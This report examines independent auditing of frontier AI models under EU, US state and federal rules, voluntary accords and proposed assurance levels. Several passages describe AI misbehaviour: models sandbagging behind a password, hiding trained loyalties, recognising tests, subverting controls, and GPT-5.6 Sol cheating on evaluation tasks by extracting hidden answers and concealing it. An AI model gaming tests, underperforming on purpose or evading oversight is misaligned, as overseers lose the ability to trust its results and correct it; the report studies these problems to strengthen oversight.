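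The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also add models trained with less compute because of their capabilities or reach. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the resulting duties. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

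The Code exempts a signatory from using an external evaluator in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the signatory searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exemptions save scarce expertise, but the first relies on the developer's own comparison of the two models, and the second applies most often when many developers are releasing new models and looking for reviewers at once.

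Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

American federal agencies also sort systems by use. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, calls a use "high-impact" when the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The agency must then complete an assessment of the likely impact that includes an independent review. The reviewer may be another employee of the same agency, and so is less separate than an Illinois auditor. But the agency must stop using a system that falls short of the memo's minimum practices unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver,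 so a bad finding can have a more immediate effect than it would in Illinois.

### What the states require

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law uses the same core template as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. All three require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. SB 315 also requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

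Unlike disclosure of that kind, the annual audit obliges a developer to use an outside evaluator. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to Wilson Sonsini. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must have suitable experience and access to all necessary materials, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

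A developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and must send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the vendor Carahsoft. For the smallest company that has to hire an auditor, even a $3 million fine is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue, so a damaging public report may matter more than the fine.

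Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. But the auditor checks the developer's conduct against a framework that the developer wrote. The framework must address subjects such as cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A developer that makes vague promises on those subjects can still pass the audit more easily than one that makes exact promises.

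California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. The text of SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly lets developers operate in California without hiring a verifier or undergoing an audit.

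SB 813's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. So far the state licenses assessors but does not require assessments, so demand for the law's verifiers would have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the courts. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A developer that expects lawsuits might therefore pay for a verifier to improve its defence.

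New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 without an audit requirement. A separate state senate bill would require an annual report from a third-party verifier. From 2029, it would also limit developers to verifiers accredited by a state office. Virginia has ordered officials to study whether a system of licensed verifiers would work.

OpenAI has endorsed the common state template as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In Illinois, SB 315 requires the state to list federal requirements that are equivalent to or stricter than its own. Complying with those can satisfy the corresponding state duties, including the audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

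### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours of its release (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto (IAPP, *A view from DC*). The July bill keeps private reviewers but also lets the federal government stop a model in an emergency.

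The lowest tier covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. These developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and must tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. As in Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, but federal regulations would set minimum requirements for that framework, which partly removes the advantage of writing vague promises. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continues, so an adverse audit can supply evidence for a lawsuit.

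Very large developers must also have a federally licensed verifier judge whether their framework and precautions are good enough, which the annual audit does not do. The bill defines "good enough" as mitigation that makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Without a reliable figure for that risk, two competent verifiers could disagree about whether the same model passes.

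A verifier's report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back bad news. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier concludes that new capabilities or a material change to the model have made an earlier favourable finding invalid, it must issue a further report within seven days. The government can also order an extra assessment after an incident.

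If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

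Because the verifier's duties cover internal use, the bill could apply to a research model like the one in the Hugging Face attack. However, mandatory assessments might not begin until at least 18 months after the bill became law, because the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have a year after it licensed the first available verifier.

The bill would also override state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in SB 315. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls overriding named state laws a bold bet, because the federal version might not survive review. It also criticises the sponsors for dropping the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. A verifier can demand documents, but perhaps only an employee knows which ones to ask for.

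### Private verifiers or the National Security Agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would have a government agency, the NSA, review covered models before their first release and again after substantial modifications. Developers would have to give the NSA access to the models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for each review, with one possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

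Gottheimer's strongest argument is that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Clearances matter most for weapons, because a private reviewer can tell that a model has given a detailed answer but may need classified information to know whether it would help a weapons programme.

More money could ease the hiring problem that Brundage and colleagues see in public agencies. The June discussion draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years and let it pay some technical experts above normal government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release its model if the government does not finish its review in time. That protects companies from endless waiting, but an understaffed agency would end up approving models by default.

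Private verification also has a capacity problem, because the licensed firms don't yet exist. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report each year on how many there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The Act would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. Otherwise, one disaster could bankrupt a verifier, and few firms might enter the business. But the protection would also make lawsuits less of a deterrent to carelessness, so deterrence would depend more on the threat of losing a licence.

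Delay is the main drawback of mandatory review before release. A developer that made four qualifying releases in a year would wait between 120 and 240 days in total if each review began only when the model was otherwise ready. Reviews that ran alongside the developer's own final tests would cause less delay. The FRONTIER Act has no routine waiting period, so a developer could release a model between the verifier's reports.

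Gottheimer says his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", as quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned against smothering innovation with burdensome rules, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Even the lighter approach has critics, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about "aggressive" auditing in the June draft.

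Both reviewers are also open to capture, meaning they could start to serve those they should be checking or some other outside interest. A private verifier may hope to keep a valuable client, though the FRONTIER Act would require it to show that it is independent of the industry. The NSA does not need the developer's business, but it conducts electronic espionage and may want a model with strong hacking skills for its own work. It also answers to a president who may want American models released quickly. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", have a bill that would instead create a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

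The NSA is better placed to review weapons and hacking capabilities just before release because of what it knows, while a licensed verifier is better placed to follow a company's internal use, security and management over several years. Congress could have both but would have to reconcile them. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Senate negotiators have also discussed letting the federal government block unsafe models and imposing a duty of care on AI companies, according to a Reuters account cited in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

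The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Gottheimer's bill went to two committees in November. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Testing and audits by agreement

Until one of these laws starts to apply, most outside review of American frontier models depends on developers' consent. That includes testing by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, which can warn a developer that a model is dangerous but cannot order the developer to stop.

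President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 expanded government testing without making it compulsory. It directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites an adviser who said Trump delayed signing that draft after industry pushback. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the final order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

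*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed the finished framework with those three companies and Meta in early August. The June order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or clearance. The 30-day period is as long as the first stage of Gottheimer's proposed review, so the two differ in practice mainly in whether a developer can decline the review or ignore its result.

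The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of controls and audits: the company's monitoring of its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing".

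The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to have the board committee meet by the end of January. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have to wait a month for the standards to judge the company by.

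No law enforces the Accord, but a company that advertised an independent audit and did not have one done could face a claim like California's against OpenAI over its safety statements.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases the need for outside review on the company's own risk assessments. Version 3, in effect since February 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing regular reports on the risks from its models. In certain circumstances, it must also appoint outside experts, who see the report with few or no redactions and publish a review of the company's reasoning. Anthropic said when it adopted the policy that its current models did not yet require outside review.

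The outside experts cannot stop a release, though they can embarrass Anthropic. The same revision dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic can also change the conditions for external review whenever it revises the policy.

### How an audit mandate fared in New York City

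New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits for longer than any of the frontier AI laws. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to help decide on hiring or promotion must first have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The employer may keep using the tool even if the audit finds large differences, although the results could help someone bring a discrimination case.

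In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers in the city. They found published audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city's rules define such tools narrowly, and each employer decides whether its tool meets the definition. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has interpreted the definition in its own favour, or has ignored the law. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

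*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the Office of the New York State Comptroller, examined New York City's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received two. Job applicants rarely know how an employer ranked them, so few have grounds to complain. Those who tried may not have reached the department, because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law. The department also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

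The frontier laws avoid some of these faults. Illinois requires developers above its thresholds to register with the state, and the FRONTIER Act would create a public federal list, so the authorities would know which developers must be audited. Revenue and computing power are also harder to dispute than whether a tool substantially assists a decision. The main question for auditors under the federal bill, whether a company has "substantially complied" with its own framework, leaves more room for dispute.

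## How deep a review goes and what access it needs

Illinois will require developers to give auditors access to all necessary materials, which leaves open what those materials are. Two auditors can give a model the same favourable assessment when one has only sent it questions and the other has read its training records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) concludes that readers cannot interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had.

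### What each kind of access can reveal

A reviewer with black-box access can send requests to a system and read its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs at least this access, because it produces concrete evidence about the system itself and carries less risk than deeper access. While lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and argue that queries alone are not enough. Later proposals for deeper access build on their argument.

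The main argument against relying on black-box testing is that a reviewer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose a reviewer sends 10,000 requests and gets no dangerous answers. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If the system handles 10 million similar requests a day, that rate would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The estimate also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and an attacker will look for ones that don't. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, and backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a hidden trigger.

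When a chatbot refuses a request, the reviewer can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or a separate filter blocked the answer. Access to the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, can help the reviewer tell whether the model was unable to answer or refused, and sometimes reveals a dangerous plan. It doesn't help when a model misbehaves without writing down why.

Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that teaches a model to refuse. With the filters switched off too, a reviewer can use this version to see what someone could do with the model after defeating its safeguards. The reviewer also needs the normal version to test how hard those safeguards are to defeat.

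A model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or fragment. A reviewer who can see these probabilities can spot a dangerous first word that the model would produce once in 100,000 attempts, without running that many attempts. This helps less with long tasks, which the reviewer still has to run from beginning to end.

Fine-tuning access lets the reviewer train the model a little further on chosen examples. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as especially valuable for models that customers can modify, because it can bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a good score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

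White-box access lets a reviewer examine the model's internals, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while handling a request. The reviewer can use these to calculate which inputs are likely to make the model fail and to look for patterns associated with lying. Those patterns are hard to interpret and can raise false alarms.

Even complete access to a model doesn't show how the company built it or uses it. Casper and colleagues call access to training data, source code, internal test results and similar material "outside-the-box access." With the training data, reviewers can find an overlap like the one in the poison chatbot's tests and see how much dangerous material got past the developer's filters, though they can't tell from it exactly what the model learned. Full internal test reports can reveal that a developer published only the results it got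 with safeguards switched on.

Interviews, incident reports and decision logs can show whether managers followed the company's rules. They provide much less evidence of what the model can do, and they may omit whatever staff did not want to write down.

Reviewers also need time to use their access. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most model evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but seldom enough to design new ones or rerun those that failed. But a developer may change the model during a longer review, so that the reviewer describes a version nobody will use.

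### Experiments with hidden behaviour

The UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how much deeper access helps. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over sandbagging, which is when a model hides its true abilities during a test. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious.

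A second team had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) by questioning them, reading transcripts and applying statistical detectors to their activations. It classified only one model correctly and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

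Fine-tuning was better at recovering hidden ability than at identifying which models were hiding it. Training on one correct worked example restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but also improved some of the honest ones. The activation detectors were more useful than questioning, though the decoy habits interfered with them. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had only one team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice round. Models trained to respond to a password may also be easier to unlock than models that developed the behaviour another way.

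*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that clever questioning can make up for shallow access. The researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other AI models to write many varied prompts. A reviewer with only black-box access could also send such prompts.

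The experiments tested different kinds of concealment. A secret loyalty affects what a model says on some subjects, so a reviewer who asks enough varied questions may expose it. If a model accurately imitates a weaker one, its answers reveal little about what it can really do. Deeper access is therefore more important for checking a claim that a model *cannot* do something than for checking many claims about how it talks.

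### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and the auditor's independence into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level measures how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether favourable or not, so an AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could support |
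|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions, visible reasoning, output probabilities, filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including its account of training | Three weeks of queries found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Some access to internals; samples of logs and training data; safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
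| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

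At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch careless work or a company that publishes only its best results, though sophisticated fraud could still succeed. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for when the parties expect cheating, such as in a future agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

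The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. One suggested definition of that group is companies that had a system no more than three months behind the best available at some point in the past year. A million-dollar fee would be at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that Illinois will require to be audited, so finding expert staff and protecting confidentiality are likely to be bigger obstacles.

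Brundage and colleagues defer the higher levels because they consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. At those levels, auditors must be sure they have seen everything important, which is hard when an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors would also need to detect changes as they happen and inspect secrets without creating new ways for them to leak. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

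Miles Brundage's non-profit institute, AVERI, promotes such audits and launched alongside the paper, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). He therefore has an interest in the scheme's success, though the paper openly states how little AAL-1 can establish.

Charnock and colleagues have a separate scale, AL1 to AL3, which covers only the access given for an evaluation. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability and AL3 for an even larger one. These levels are easy to confuse with the AAL levels, but the two don't match. An AAL-1 auditor sees output probabilities, which this scale places at AL2.

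Some outside reviewers now get more than AAL-1 access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four assessors OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 will receive material such as training checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Apollo Research will test claims including that training did not encourage models to subvert controls and that models have not tried to do so during internal use, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Querying a finished model could not settle either claim, because the evidence is in the company's training records and usage logs.

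### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with access close to AAL-1. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a "railfree" version, and read the model's raw reasoning. It also gave METR a setup guide for its coding software, along with updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's Frontier Risk Report.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

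| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far outside the tests' reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR estimates the horizon by finding the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so the longest tasks strongly affect the estimate. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of those tasks. Deeper access would not have resolved the disagreement, which is about what should count as success.

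METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing systems at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An important part of the evidence therefore came from the company under review, as expected at AAL-1.

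The model also concealed some of its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, because this suggested the company would notice worse tendencies too. The Hugging Face attack the following month weakens that reassurance, but it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about research ability. METR had warned that if later models appeared to behave better, they might only have learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional pre-release evaluation could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

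METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

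### When a model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes it unsafe for testers to assume that the model will behave in use roughly as it does in a test. METR observed substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research had earlier raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might have reflected awareness of the test.

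Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 90 per cent of those models and never flags a safe one. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. But suppose nine in ten of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well throughout. The test then catches only 9 per cent of dangerous models, and a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 9.2 per cent. Repeating the test doesn't help if those models recognise it by the same clue each time.

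Less capable models have this problem too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. Internal signs of awareness persisted when the researchers rewrote the prompts, and altering the models' activations could strengthen or weaken those signs.

A reviewer with access to a model's internals might try to suppress its awareness of being tested. But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that this awareness takes several forms that affect behaviour differently. Lowering the overall rate could leave the most misleading form in place. The paper recommends that testers report which forms they find.

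Logs of ordinary use are a useful check because ordinary use gives the model fewer cues that it is being tested. But they come too late to prevent harm during that use, and they may contain no examples of a rare situation. Even at AAL-3, an auditor would have to both test the model and monitor its real work.

### Leaks, weak measurement and false assurance

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders deep access. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack. Reviewers who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

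Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the model's weights on their own servers and letting reviewers run analyses remotely. For the most sensitive documents, they can use a secure room, temporary accounts and a log of every file a reviewer opens. Companies already use similar arrangements when they examine each other's secrets before a merger. Newer methods hide each side's material from the other, so that the developer cannot see the test questions and train for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Because secure rooms and remote analysis are available now, the risk of leaks is a better reason to control deep access than to refuse it.

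Better access does less to fix weak measurement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of interacting agents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier AI risks and notes that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems.

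Auditors can state the limits of their reviews. Brundage and colleagues want each report to give its scope, its assurance level and anything the company refused to show. They also suggest that auditors set their measures and criteria before seeing the results. This stops auditors from picking a convenient answer, but it can't make a poor test accurate. METR, for example, already had a standard rule for handling cheating, which produced a figure of 11.3 hours, but still did not trust the result.

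The most serious objection is that a favourable review can give false assurance, leading people to trust a company more than the evidence justifies. After Anthropic gave six METR researchers broad access to its systems, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he called the likely result "sampling error dressed up as assurance", saying that such a team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents.

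Even an accurate review can mislead if people treat one product as representative of the whole company, or if the developer later changes the system. Because of such changes, Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire after a set time or when an important condition changes. For example, a finding about GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking filters on would not have covered OpenAI's July test without them.

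Expiry rules work only if the auditor learns of the change that triggers them, and at AAL-1 the developer usually has to report it. Stating an audit's limits helps only the people who read them, and a company can still advertise an independent audit without mentioning that the auditor spent three weeks sending queries. Requiring companies to state the assurance level and expiry conditions wherever they advertise the audit would make this harder.

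### One coding model at AAL-1 and AAL-2

Suppose a company wants to release a model that writes and runs code, and the company makes the seven claims below. The model and its results are invented, but the auditor's powers follow the published levels.

| Company's claim | At AAL-1 | At AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves fewer than 10 per cent of a set of hacking exercises | Tested with queries | Tested with fine-tuning and some access to internals as well |
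| Filters block 98 per cent of requests for help with hacking | Tested with the filters on and off | Tested under heavier attack |
| Customers will get the same model that the auditor tested | Trusted | Verified by comparing the two models' outputs statistically |
| The company ran its own tests as described | Trusted | Verified for the tests the auditor repeats |
| Managers followed the release checklist | Trusted | Verified from records and interviews |
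| The company removed hacking manuals from the training data | Trusted | Partly verified from a sample |
| The company has no stronger model in internal use | Trusted | Still trusted |

The AAL-1 auditor spends four weeks on the model and finds that it solves 6 of 100 hacking exercises. She reports no evidence against the first claim under ordinary prompting. The company tells her its own tests gave a figure of 4 per cent. She has no logs to verify this, so she reports it as the company's statement.

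The AAL-2 auditor fine-tunes the model on one worked solution, after which the model solves 31 of the 100 exercises. He can't conclude that the model was sandbagging, because experiments by Taylor and colleagues show that models that aren't sandbagging sometimes improve in the same way. But he can still warn the company, without knowing why the model improved, that a small amount of training makes it much more dangerous. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the original claim gives them and the public little protection.

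He also finds that the company ran its own test five times, scored 4, 8, 9, 11 and 12 per cent, and reported only the lowest score. The average was 8.8 per cent, so the claim of less than 10 per cent still holds, but the company misrepresented its evidence. He learns from the decision records that a manager signed the release checklist two days before the last run finished. The AAL-1 auditor had no access to the records that revealed these facts.

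If the company has hidden a stronger internal model from both auditors, the extra months may make no difference. The AAL-2 auditor sees samples of the logs and records of how the company allocates its computing power, but he has to assume the company did not prepare them to deceive him. He may learn of the model only if an employee or a stray log entry reveals it.

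## Evaluators who work inside the company

The two auditors of the coding model could have learned of a stronger internal model only by luck, from an employee or a stray log entry. An embedded evaluator has many more chances to come across one. The evaluator still answers to an outside employer, but reads the company's records on the company's computers and can ask its engineers to explain those records.

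If a finished model lets testers shut it down every time they try, the developer may have trained it to do well on that particular test, according to John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade Research, cited in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Testers can miss this because only the training data and logs would show it.

TecnoAndroid also reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, think resident outsiders could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That is hard to establish, because an outsider might have questioned the isolation of the test environment, but OpenAI's own engineers worked there every day and did not find the gaps in time. Steidley's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the outsider being more alert than the staff.

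### From a claim to a published report

OpenAI wants an assessment to start from a safety claim, which is a specific statement that bears on a model's safety and can be tested with evidence. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the claim should also name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. At OpenAI, Apollo Research has agreed to test four claims about subversion. Subversion means a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

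Next, the two sides agree on which evidence is relevant to each claim. For its work on subversion, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, and reinforcement learning records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can also query intermediate checkpoints. With this material, an evaluator could find cases where the model got around a check, see whether it received a high reward for doing so, and test later checkpoints to see whether the behavior became more common.

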